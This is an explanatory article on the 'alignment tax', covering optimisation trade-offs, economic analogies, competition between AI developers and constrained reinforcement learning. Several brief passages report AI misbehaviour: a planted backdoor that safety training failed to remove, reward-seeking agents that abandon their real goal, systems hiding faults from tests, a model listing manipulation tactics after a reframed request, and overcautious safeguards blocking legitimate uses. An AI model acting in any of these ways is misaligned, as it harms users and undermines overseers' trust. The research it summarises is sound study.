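# Does making AI systems safe have to make them less efficient?

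## What a safety constraint is and how its cost is measured

Developers limit how AI systems may carry out their tasks. A chatbot must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. A coding agent, meaning a language model that runs commands on a computer on its own, must ask before it deletes files. A driverless car must give way to a pedestrian even when it could squeeze past. Each of these rules is an alignment constraint, meaning a requirement that an AI system behave as its developers or society intend, which limits what the system may do while pursuing its task. Such constraints can make a system slower, more expensive or less capable, and researchers disagree about whether this is avoidable.

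A safety constraint is separate from the method used to enforce it. A company can keep its chatbot from explaining nerve agents by training it to refuse, by deleting the relevant chemistry from its training data, or by running a second model that screens every answer. The constraint is the same in each case but the loss of efficiency differs, so a figure for "the cost of safety" usually applies to only one method.

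### What efficiency can mean

Efficiency is how much useful work a system delivers for a given amount of computing, time, money or human attention. People can misunderstand each other because they measure it differently. Engineers might count the share of tasks a system completes, the computing behind each answer, or the seconds a user waits. With agents, the scarce resource is often the attention of whoever has to approve their actions. Managers may care most about the months that safety work adds before release. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests the effect of adding synthetic documents to a model's training text, also considers how complicated a safety measure is to implement, arguing that developers are more likely to adopt one that fits their existing training process.

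A safety measure can have no downside on one of these counts and a large one on another. *EcoAlign* (2025) describes a method that searches through possible responses before a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, gives its answer. The average safety score rose from 55.2 to 91.8 and the usefulness score from 70.4 to 85.8, but each answer cost about 32 times as much and took about 16 times as long. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a method that mixes models' next-word scores while generating an answer, increased one small model's average response time from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. A faster setting kept about 80% of the safety benefit and took roughly double the original response time.

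### Four versions of one system

In optimisation theory, the objective is the quantity a designer wants to maximise or minimise, and the feasible set contains every option that satisfies the constraints. An option is dominated if another feasible option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The undominated options form the Pareto frontier, along which any gain on one objective means a loss on another.

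Suppose a developer has four versions of the same agent and has run each on 10,000 tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed | Harmful incidents per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30 |
| B | 88% | 12 |
| C | 80% | 20 |
| D | 70% | 3 |

If the developer sets a limit of 35 incidents, all four versions are feasible and it picks A. The constraint is slack because the developer would have picked A without it, so its cost is zero. A limit of 15 is binding because it rules out A. The best remaining version is B, and the cost is the resulting drop in task success, 2 percentage points. Under a limit of 5, only D is feasible, and the cost is 20 points.

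B completes more tasks than C and causes fewer incidents, so there is no reason to choose C under any limit on incidents. C is therefore dominated, and the frontier consists of A, B and D. A company selling C can switch to B, complete 8% more of its tasks and avoid 8 incidents per 10,000. Its engineers might well conclude that safety and efficiency go together. Engineers at a company selling A would conclude the opposite, and both groups would be right about the switch their own company faces.

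Whether an option is dominated also depends on which objectives one counts. In the *EcoAlign* comparison, ordinary answering is dominated if only safety and usefulness count, but it is on the frontier if money counts too, because it is the cheapest option. Graph of Thoughts, a rival search method, is dominated in both cases because *EcoAlign*'s method beats it on safety, usefulness, cost and delay.

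Further along the frontier, avoiding an incident means giving up more task success. Moving from A to B lowers success by 2 points and avoids 18 incidents, a loss of about 0.11 points, or about 11 completed tasks, per incident avoided. Moving from B to D lowers success by another 18 points and avoids 9 more incidents, a loss of 2 points, or 200 completed tasks, per incident avoided.

These rates approximate what economists and engineers call a shadow price, the amount of the main objective lost per unit of tightening a constraint (in mathematics, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier). *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of minimizing (*x* − 2)² subject to *x* ≤ 1. The best permitted choice is *x* = 1, where the value is 1. Relaxing the bound by 0.01 lowers that value by about 0.02, so the shadow price is 2. This rate holds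 only for small changes. Relaxing the bound by a whole unit lowers the value by 1 rather than 2, because it reaches its minimum of zero at *x* = 2, and relaxing the bound further has no benefit. The shadow price is zero when a constraint is slack, meaning that the best choice does not reach its limit.

With only four versions to choose from, the success rate falls in jumps as the limit tightens. Tightening the limit from 15 incidents to 12 doesn't lower the success rate, but tightening it from 12 to 11 lowers it by 18 points. A developer that could split its tasks at random between versions would smooth out the jumps. Sending two ninths of the tasks to B and the rest to D would result in 5 incidents per 10,000 and 74% success, so a limit of 5 would lower the success rate by 16 points instead of 20. Between 12 and 3 incidents, tightening the limit by one incident would then lower the success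 rate by exactly 2 points.

A designer can also limit the safeguard's own mistakes. *UtilityBench* (2026) limits unnecessary refusals, in which a language model declines a question it could have answered. It shows that this limit is equivalent to a fixed penalty, known as the limit's shadow price, for each unnecessary refusal.

The list of versions has been fixed so far, but in practice engineers add to it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* separates two routes to a safer system: better safety techniques push the frontier outward, so that the same sacrifice buys more safety, while a bigger "safety budget" means that the developer accepts a larger sacrifice. A new version E with 89% success and 5 incidents would push the frontier outward, cutting the cost of the 5-incident limit from 20 points to 1. Moving from B to D would take a bigger safety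 budget. According to the post, the model breaks down when a developer takes safety measures to satisfy regulators, staff or the public, since those measures may not be the ones that reduce risk with the least sacrifice, which is one way a company could end up selling C.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers usually call these costs the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developers' time, computing and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment destroys all performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and no system.

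Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in August 2019. In the talk, he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Christiano used the phrase fairly narrowly, for the gap between an AI that is competent and one that is robustly trying to do what he wants. When he posted the main slide as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah commented that the tax there applied to alignment and not to the separate problem of making systems competent or reliable. Later writers have applied the phrase to almost any safety measure, including content filters.

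Yudkowsky's own concern was delay. In Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time*, a page from 2017, he compared a careful project to build advanced AI with one that cuts every corner but has similar computing power and the same ideas about capabilities. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. His reasons included extra testing, extra components for monitoring, and human reviewers who limit how fast everything else can go. He also cited examples from other fields, including NASA software that was almost free of bugs and cost 100 times as much per line. He relied on analogies and his judgement of how engineering projects usually go, not on measurements, but his argument makes it hard to believe that there would be no delay.

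Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, sorted the ways in which a safe system can fall behind its rivals into performance, cost and date. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar division of the tax itself. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, speaks of

- performance taxes, where the aligned model does worse at some task than an unaligned baseline;
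- development taxes, the researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback that go into aligning it;
- time-to-deployment taxes, the calendar time between having a pretrained model (one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training) and having one that is aligned enough to release.

Leike guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model underneath it. Most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the percentage would fall as models grow. The delay from this work fell from about nine months to about three because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the delay to stay short, because models would at some point become too capable for the same techniques, and the infrastructure for new ones would take time to build.

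Leike proposes measuring lost performance as extra computing. Suppose the unaligned model scores *Z* on some ability and the aligned model scores lower. If the aligned model needs *T*% more computing at the time of use to reach *Z*, the tax is *T*%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of its tasks, but that figure counts all four answers. The model would have produced one of them anyway, so the extra computing is 30%.

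The conversion can change how bad a loss looks. Version D succeeds on 70% of tasks. If the developer can detect failures and a second attempt succeeds as often as a first, retrying the failed 30% adds 21 points and brings D to 91%, slightly above A, for 30% more computing. Incidents would rise from 3 to about 4. The assumption about second attempts is the weak point. If D fails because it lacks knowledge it needs or refuses that type of task, it will fail again, however much computing the developer adds.

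The average cost of a safety constraint can also hide large differences between actions. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* points out that making 0.1% of an AI system's actions a hundred times as costly adds only about 10% to the total cost. This approach depends on identifying the dangerous actions beforehand, and the post acknowledges that risk might be too widely spread for that.

How much a given percentage matters to a developer depends on the market. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch. He was much less concerned about the tax on AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise its share to 11%.

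### The choice of baseline

Each of these figures is a difference from a baseline. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, complains that researchers had used the term "alignment tax" without defining it mathematically, and had mostly compared benchmark scores before and after alignment. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) explicitly defines the tax this way, as the pretrained model's score on a general test minus its score after safety training.

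The pretrained model is an odd baseline for a commercial product, because few customers want a model that continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even with worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. The tax on usability is therefore well below zero when measured against GPT-3. But the same training also taught InstructGPT to be helpful, so the comparison cannot separate that gain from any loss due to safety. Leike also gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, so the tax is positive when measured against the same generator without them.

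Suppose the developer releases B, which completes 88% of tasks. That is 28 percentage points more than the pretrained model it was built on, which completed 60%, and 8 points more than C, the previous product. But it is 2 points less than A, the best version the developer could have built without regard to safety.

Only the comparison with A shows whether safety reduces efficiency. It is also the hardest to make, because companies seldom finish and test the unsafe system they decided against. It should include what the safety team's time and computing would have achieved elsewhere. Yudkowsky makes this kind of comparison between two imagined projects, which is partly why he had to argue from analogy.

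A comparison must also hold the level of safety fixed, because B's 2 points and D's 20 are for different levels of safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the burden of alignment as the amount of a given resource that a given method needs to bring a model from a given starting point to a fixed safety target. Researchers can estimate it by counting the failures that a fixed search finds, measuring the training needed to reach the target, or measuring the ability lost on the way. Each estimate can mislead, because the search may be weak, the training recipe poor, or the test of ability too narrow. Canale's experiments show how much the method matters. He planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, in models of five sizes. Trainers who knew the trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples, whereas safety training without that knowledge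 failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

Some definitions assume that safety measures must reduce performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety training that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. This excludes measures that leave performance unchanged and those that improve it, which would have a negative tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, finds that studies of the tax have measured several different things. It recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

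## The arguments for and against an inevitable trade-off

People who think safety must make AI systems less efficient can point to a basic result about optimisation. Suppose a developer chooses from a set of options *X* to maximise a fixed objective *f*. A safety constraint removes some options and leaves a smaller set *S*. The best option in *S* cannot score higher on *f* than the best option in *X*, and it matches that score only if at least one of the best options in *X* already meets the constraint.

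The proof is short. Let *x* be a best option in *X* and *s* a best option in *S*. Since *s* is also in *X*, *f*(*s*) cannot exceed *f*(*x*). If some best option in *X* obeys the constraint, the developer can still choose it, so the two values are equal. Conversely, if *f*(*s*) equals *f*(*x*), nothing in *X* beats *s*. That makes *s* one of the best options in *X*, and *s* obeys the constraint. (The proof assumes that best options exist, as they always do when the options are finite in number.)

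Economists used to reason in the same way about pollution. According to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, by Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, virtually all economists thought that making firms pollute less restricted their options and so "by definition" reduced their profits, until the business professor Michael Porter disputed this.

Nobody disputes the proof, so an optimist has to deny one of its assumptions. The developer might not have chosen the best option even without the constraint. The objective *f* might be a poor measure of what people want, or leave out some of the costs. The constraint might lead engineers to invent options that were not in *X*. Other people might also change their behaviour because of the constraint, which the proof leaves out.

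### Dials between safety and capability

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that any plan for building safe advanced AI will include what he calls dials, which are choices that trade safety against capability. Testing before release is one example, since it takes staff, computing and time that could have gone into the next model. Human review is another, because waiting for people to understand its plans slows a system down. Developers also decide how much money, computing and internet access to give a system. More of each helps the system do its job but makes a failure harder to contain. Finally, they decide how cautiously it should follow laws and social customs. A very cautious system breaks fewer rules but passes up some actions that would have been good.

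Byrnes accepts that some testing also helps capability, because engineers learn how their system behaves. But testing beyond the amount that is best for capability involves a trade-off. Suppose a system's capability after *t* weeks of testing is 100 − (*t* − 4)². A developer that stops after two weeks, with a score of 96, could improve both safety and capability by testing for two more weeks. After week four, more testing lowers capability, but slowly at first. A fifth week lowers the score by 1 point, while continuing to week eight lowers it by 16. So even if every system involves a trade-off, the first step towards safety can reduce capability very little, provided that capability changes smoothly around its peak. By contrast, a rule that a person must approve every action reduces capability substantially from the start.

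One critic of Byrnes's argument pointed out that a list of examples does not prove that every possible design has a dial. The critic then tried to imagine a design without one, where more testing and human review would add no safety. That could happen if the system hid its faults too well for any test to find, but then cautious people would not want to release it, which is a much larger sacrifice. It could also happen if everyone were already certain that the system is safe, which the critic thought wildly improbable in the near future.

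Another essay goes further and conjectures that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is an unsafe agent that achieves more of it. This would mean that ties in the restricted-set result are rare. The author expects that someone could define "safe", "agent" and "achieves" precisely enough to prove the conjecture, but has not done so. Even if it is true, the better unsafe agent is only known to exist among all possible agents, and a developer might not know how to build it. One commenter thought that essentially every agent is safe below some level of capability, probably not far above that of an average human.

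Byrnes does not think that a trade-off between safety and capability is a reason to abandon a plan. He would discard the plan if an unsafe AI could do things that a safe one could never do, even with extra time and computing, and the safe one would be too weak to help with safety research on more advanced systems. Otherwise, he wants to know how much less efficient the safe AI would be.

### Missed options and missing costs

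Some developers could make their systems both safer and more efficient because they have not found their best option. In the earlier example, a limit of 15 incidents would force the company selling version C to switch to B, which also completes more tasks. But the company could already have switched to B without the limit, or to A, which completes even more. The limit causes the improvement only if the company would not otherwise have looked for a better version.

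A developer can also choose badly by counting completed tasks and ignoring the cost of incidents. Suppose each incident costs the company as much in repairs, refunds and lost customers as it earns from 50 completed tasks. Per 10,000 tasks, A completes 9,000 and causes 30 incidents, so its net value is equal to 7,500 completed tasks. B completes 8,800 with 12 incidents, for a net value of 8,200. D, the safest version, completes 7,000 with 3 incidents, for a net value of 6,850. B is the best of the four versions if an incident costs as much as the company earns from between about 11 and 200 tasks. In that range, a limit of 15 incidents would not change the best choice, because B already meets it.

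Safety problems can also prevent a system from being used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back the development of capabilities, because people cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in automated research or in products. A regulator or large customer can have the same effect by refusing to accept a system, whatever its benchmark scores.

A company that already counts these losses will choose B without a rule, so this argument works best against companies that miscount them. It also assumes that the company bears the losses. Byrnes points out that developers do not have to carry insurance that makes them pay for the damage a catastrophic accident would do to society. He doubts that insurance could cover the worst cases, since there might be nobody left to sue the insurer. If outsiders bear most of the losses from an incident, A remains the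 most profitable version even when B is better for society as a whole.

### Proxy objectives

Developers usually train or select a system with a proxy objective, a measurable score that they optimise in place of what people want. The restricted-set result then applies to the score, and a constraint that lowers the score can still bring the system closer to what people want.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the system's score. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and they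 leave out diversity as well. At first the system shows posts in chronological or random order, which is good for diversity and well-being. With some illustrative numbers for that starting point, optimising the score has the following effect:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
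| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below where it started. A rule that stopped the system at a score of 10 would lower the score by about 4 points and raise the true value by about 6.

The fall happens because the system can always take a little from diversity or well-being and use the freed attention to raise revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles down, everything missing from the score ends up at its minimum. In the table, the damage stops at 14.14 because pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. Under their general assumptions, however, lowering one thing always frees resources for another. They also prove that the true value can fall below any level if large enough changes to the world in any direction are impossible or bad, and at least one of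 the neglected things can get bad enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must leave everything outside its score unchanged, so any gain in the score is a real gain. But with these starting numbers the rule prevents all progress, since revenue and engagement can grow only by taking attention from diversity and well-being. The true value stays at 16, which is better than 14.14 but worse than 20. The designers can do better by changing the score as they go. If they first freeze engagement and well-being and let the robot balance revenue against diversity, these both go to 5 and the true value rises to 18. Balancing engagement against well-being then brings it to 20. The paper proves that this procedure reaches the best outcome in general, given some conditions on the shape of the value and resource functions. The procedure requires designers who know what they care about and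 a robot that can leave the rest of the world alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the second requirement to remain difficult to meet.

Optimising a score can be harmful even when the score is only slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its real goal. The agent receives a large reward at the goal, but then spends a long time in an ordinary state. If the score adds a twentieth of that reward for being in the intermediate state, the agent gets a higher average score by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

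Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study very capable agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. They prove that the score must contain a minimum amount of information about people's preferences if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs because most particular outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that identifying one outcome would take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of outcomes. The basic bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the amount of information would still be unmanageable.

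They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However small the information budget, some score that fits within it can do good if the agent pursues it weakly enough. The agent then does better on average than one that acts without any information about its environment or people's preferences. This result requires the mild condition that some of the best uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others. The theorem guarantees that a suitable strength exists, but a developer still has to find it.

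Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capability also limits the value it can produce, and they describe reducing risk without this sacrifice as an open problem. If designers could write down exactly what people want, the limit would be unnecessary and would reduce the agent's value. The proxy argument is strong because designers cannot do this and so cannot build the ideal agent.

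### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have had a similar dispute about pollution rules since the 1990s, with the advantage that they could look at what firms spent. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argue that the traditional view wrongly assumes that technology, products and customers' needs stay fixed. They say well-designed rules prompt firms to innovate, and the savings can offset part of the cost of complying or even exceed it. This became known as the Porter hypothesis.

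One of Porter and van der Linde's examples is Dow Chemical, which had to close some of its wastewater evaporation ponds. It redesigned the process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. The electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this would be impossible, but the replacement improved average quality and lowered operating costs. Porter and van der Linde also cite a study of 181 measures to reduce waste at 29 chemical plants, only one of which raised net costs. That study is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers measures that the plants had adopted, and the plants named the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation.

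If a redesign is profitable, firms should make it without a law. Ambec and Barla list this objection among the main criticisms of the hypothesis, which seems to require that firms systematically ignore profitable opportunities. Porter and van der Linde accept that implication. They argue that managers have limited attention and incomplete information, and had little experience with environmental problems. When firms joined a voluntary US government programme that gave advice on saving energy, nearly 80% of their lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not carried them out before joining.

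Even well-informed firms can leave a profitable technology unused. Newswise (2001) reports a researcher named Farmer's explanation that every firm prefers to wait for another to try it first. The first firm pays to find out whether the technology works and bears the loss alone if it doesn't, while competitors can copy a success without that expense. Resources' *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy* likewise notes that firms struggle to keep others from using their environmental inventions, which weakens the incentive to do the research. A rule that applies to the whole industry removes the option of waiting.

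Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, reply that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. They say that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms, it would be hard not to find some that benefited. Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* gives their figures for the United States in 1992 as $102 billion in costs and less than $2 billion in offsetting savings. Officials at Dow and three other firms that Porter and van der Linde had cited said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their companies.

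Porter and van der Linde have better evidence for a more modest claim, that people overestimate the cost of rules before the rules take effect. Paper mills expected to pay $16.40 per ton to comply with one set of rules but paid between $4.00 and $5.50. Analysts predicted that permits to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide would at first cost $300 to $600 or more, but they sold for about $170 to $250. People making early estimates tend not to account for inventions that lower the cost of complying. Complying still cost the mills money, however, and *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* found that the evidence for the full hypothesis was still conflicting after two decades.

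The same could happen to an AI developer. A limit of 5 incidents might push its engineers to build version E from the earlier example, which completes 89% of tasks. If the developer used to sell C, the limit would have raised its completion rate by 9 points. But once the engineers know how to build E, they may also see how to build a version that completes 93% of tasks and causes 25 incidents. The restricted-set result then applies again to the larger set of options, and the limit lowers the highest completion rate the developer can offer by 4 points.

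### The case for a negative tax

In 2024 a group of alignment researchers argued against treating an alignment tax of zero as the best case. They wrote that companies are going to build more powerful AI anyway, so the most useful safety techniques are those that also make a system more capable, because competitors would then have to adopt them. The group had surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers, most of whom rejected the statement that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. A commenter noted that the statement is extreme, so someone can reject it and still expect a large tax.

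Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Leading companies adopted it because customers preferred the resulting models, which were also less toxic. Another example was rewarding each step of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The group credited this with making OpenAI's o1 model more capable and harder to trick, though OpenAI had not disclosed whether it used the method. They were most excited about the speculative idea of building other agents' interests into an AI system's own goals.

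One reply was that these techniques have two parts, and only one of them improves the system. An agent that thinks through the consequences of a plan before acting will make fewer mistakes. But an agent that also checks whether the plan is ethical takes slightly longer than one that only checks whether it will work, so the ethical check has a running cost. The same critic thought that a company could strip the safety part out of human feedback by telling its raters to reward helpful answers and ignore harmful ones. He doubted that this would make the model less capable. (Experiments on safety training, which a later section covers, measure some of these effects.)

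The group conceded that whole techniques do not fit neatly into one category, but thought researchers would find some whose safety and capability benefits can't be separated. They imagined that even a company that cares only about money would have to include the safe component of such a technique, because its product would be worse without it. The group did not have a clear example, and human feedback isn't one if the critic is right about the raters.

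Another commenter argued that an agent must do worse at its own goal if it also has to serve someone else's. This is easy to prove for an agent that maximises *A* + *B*, which cannot achieve more of *A* than an agent with the same options that maximises *A* alone. The group answered that the agent's designers should make other people's interests part of its own goal, so that there is no outside goal to serve. The agent would still achieve no more of *A*, but its success would no longer be measured by *A* alone. The group also suspected that many social skills depend on taking other people's interests into account. In that case the agent would have options that a selfish agent lacks, and the proof would not apply.

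Commenters also pointed out that safety research can improve AI on average while dangerous AI remains easier to build than safe AI. The group agreed, and said that safe techniques would have to be powerful enough to draw developers away from the dangerous ones. Byrnes could accept the group's view that a good technique moves the whole frontier between safety and performance outward, but that a developer on the new frontier still has to give up some performance for more safety.

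### How the tax changes with capability

A tax that is high today might be low for future systems, or the other way round. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, proposes treating the tax as a function of how capable the technology is. At each level of investment in capability, the tax is the ratio between that investment and the investment in safety needed to keep the risk acceptable.

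Engineers can solve some problems once and then apply the solution cheaply, as with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. If a solution costs $10 million in total, that is 10% of the investment in a technology that has received $100 million, but only 1% once investment reaches $1 billion. Other problems grow with the technology. In computer security, new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in, so defenders have to keep spending. Many problems require both an expensive initial solution and modest spending indefinitely afterward.

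Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax for AI peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as humans have few ways to cause a global catastrophe, because their developers still have far more power than they do. By the time systems are strongly superintelligent, researchers (or earlier AI systems) will have had a lot of practice at alignment and may know how to build minds that need little supervision. Between these two stages, AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. He says he isn't very confident in this. His argument depends on safety research eventually keeping up, and one commenter doubted that AI systems would become good enough at philosophical reasoning, where answers are hard to check.

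*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) allows for a similar pattern in its mathematical model of a designer who limits what an AI may do. In one version, the AI's bias (the gap between its aims and the designer's) falls as capability rises. In another, very powerful systems are aligned while intermediate ones are quite biased. These are assumptions, not findings about real systems, but they show why a low tax on current models is poor evidence about the tax on later ones.

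### Impossibility results for public advice

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026) that one trade-off is unavoidable under certain assumptions. They start with an everyday case in which Claude Opus 5.5 refuses to help a user make a coworker unhappy. But if the user claims to expect such treatment and asks what to look out for, the model lists tactics, which a hostile user can apply. The question is whether a clever enough AI could find advice that helps only the honest user.

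Their model has a defender and an attacker, who play a single game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs but cannot do all the calculations needed to find their best strategies. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. The following cannot all be true:

- The advice lets the defender work out her best strategy in every game.
- In at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker work out his.
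- Both players can read and understand the same advice, and the AI cannot tell them apart.

The theorem covers almost all games of this kind, excluding only those with certain coincidental ties. The attacker can solve every problem the defender can, plus those that reduce to computing a determinant, including many systems of linear equations, but no harder ones.

A small game shows how the proof works. A guard can watch the left door or the right door, and a burglar picks one. The guard loses 3 if the burglar gets in on the left and 1 if he gets in on the right. Her best strategy is to watch the left door three quarters of the time, because then she loses 0.75 on average wherever he goes. If the burglar knows this strategy, he can tell that both doors are worth using. He then looks for the probability *q* of going left that makes the guard's two choices equally good. Solving 1 − *q* = 3*q*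 gives *q* = 1/4. This game is easy to solve from scratch, but in a huge game, finding the first strategy is hard, while getting from there to the second only takes linear equations. An AI that publishes the defender's strategy has therefore also done the hard part of finding the attacker's.

The result does not apply to an AI that gives slightly worse advice, since the first condition requires perfect help in every game. It also assumes that some efficiently solvable problems are harder than computing determinants, which computer scientists widely believe but have not proved. If there were no such problems, the attacker would need no help. Any two of the three conditions can hold together, since the AI can tell only the defender, tell everyone, or tell no one.

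Mattsson and colleagues also study players who lack information instead of computing power. In one game, two players search for a treasure in one of two places and split it if they pick the same one, so each expects half. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, she expects three quarters, but if it tells both, she is back to half. In another game, even public advice can help the defender and not the attacker, because the AI can withhold some of it. There are four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win outright, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. If the AI tells both players the situation only in the first two, the defender's expected payoff rises from a half to three quarters, whereas full disclosure leaves it at a half.

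Developers can weaken the third condition by vetting users or asking questions that an honest user could answer more easily than an attacker could, though an attacker who expects enough benefit will pretend to be honest. The size of this trade-off therefore depends on how well a developer can tell honest users from attackers. The theorem concerns misuse by people, so it doesn't show whether an AI that pursues its own aims can be both safe and capable.

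In another of their examples, where the players' interests partly overlap, the defender does better with fewer options. She can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. Without an AI, she declines, the attacker responds with the move that suits her, and she gets 3. If an AI can privately tell her the fact, the attacker expects her to guess correctly and changes his move, so she gets only 2. If the AI could commit to staying silent, she would get 3 again. The restricted-set result does not apply here because it assumes the attacker's behaviour stays fixed.

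### Competition between developers

Competition has the same structure, and it can make a small safety cost decisive. Suppose two companies split a market worth 100, and a safeguard costs each of them 2. A company that drops the safeguard alone takes 10 from its rival because its product is slightly faster. Each product sold without the safeguard also costs each company 8 in lost public trust. If both keep the safeguard, each earns 48. If only one drops it, that company earns 52 and the other earns 30. If both drop it, each earns 34. Whatever its rival does, a company earns 4 more by dropping the safeguard, so both drop it and each earns 14 less than if both had kept it. A rule requiring both to keep it would therefore make each company richer, though a company would lose money if the rule applied only to it.

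A small slowdown can also compound. If a developer's capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. If a rival gives up 10% of its pace for safety, its capability grows about 42-fold. This effect matters most if companies use their own models to build the next ones.

Competition can push even careful developers to cut back on safety. Redwood Research describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which has sensible views about risk but believes that a competitor a year behind would cause a disaster if it caught up. Each month of safety work then adds some risk, because it gives the competitor time to catch up. Such a developer will put more into safety if its lead grows, although Redwood Research expects this effect to be weak in practice because advances spread between companies.

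Byrnes expects that ambitious, optimistic or desperate people will turn their dials towards capability unless something stops them, so he wants the lowest possible tax together with some form of coordination. One reply was that governments need dials whose settings they can check and enforce, even if companies complain about the tax, rather than the lowest possible tax. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to check the settings, but thought that the size of the tax would still matter because no enforcement is perfect. More people will evade an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax, and someone determined to avoid it could train an AI in a hidden basement or on a barge at sea.

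## Reinforcement learning under safety limits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers often write a safety requirement as an explicit limit, and they can train the same simulated robot with and without it. This makes it easier to measure how much a safety limit reduces performance here than in most commercial products.

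### Constrained decision processes

A Markov decision process describes mathematically an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and the situation then changes, partly by chance. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy and is usually a neural network. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number that measures harm at each step, for example 1 if a robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise.

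Let *R*(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over one run of the task, *H*(π) its expected total harm, and *d* the limit. The agent's problem is then to

maximise *R*(π) subject to *H*(π) ≤ *d*.

The limit applies to the average across runs. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 harmful steps per run. A robot that does no harm in 39 of 40 runs but does harm at every step of the other averages 25, so it passes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to this form of limit because it can permit rare catastrophes.

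### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a penalty and let the training process find the size of the penalty. The penalty weight is λ (lambda), and the agent tries to maximise

*R*(π) − λ(*H*(π) − *d*).

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average reward and harm.
2. Change the policy a little in the direction that raises *R* − λ*H*.
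3. Replace λ with λ + η(*H* − *d*), or with zero if that number is negative. Here η is a small step size.

The weight therefore rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it. Without the floor at zero, an agent that stayed well within its limit would end up with a negative weight, which would reward it for doing harm.

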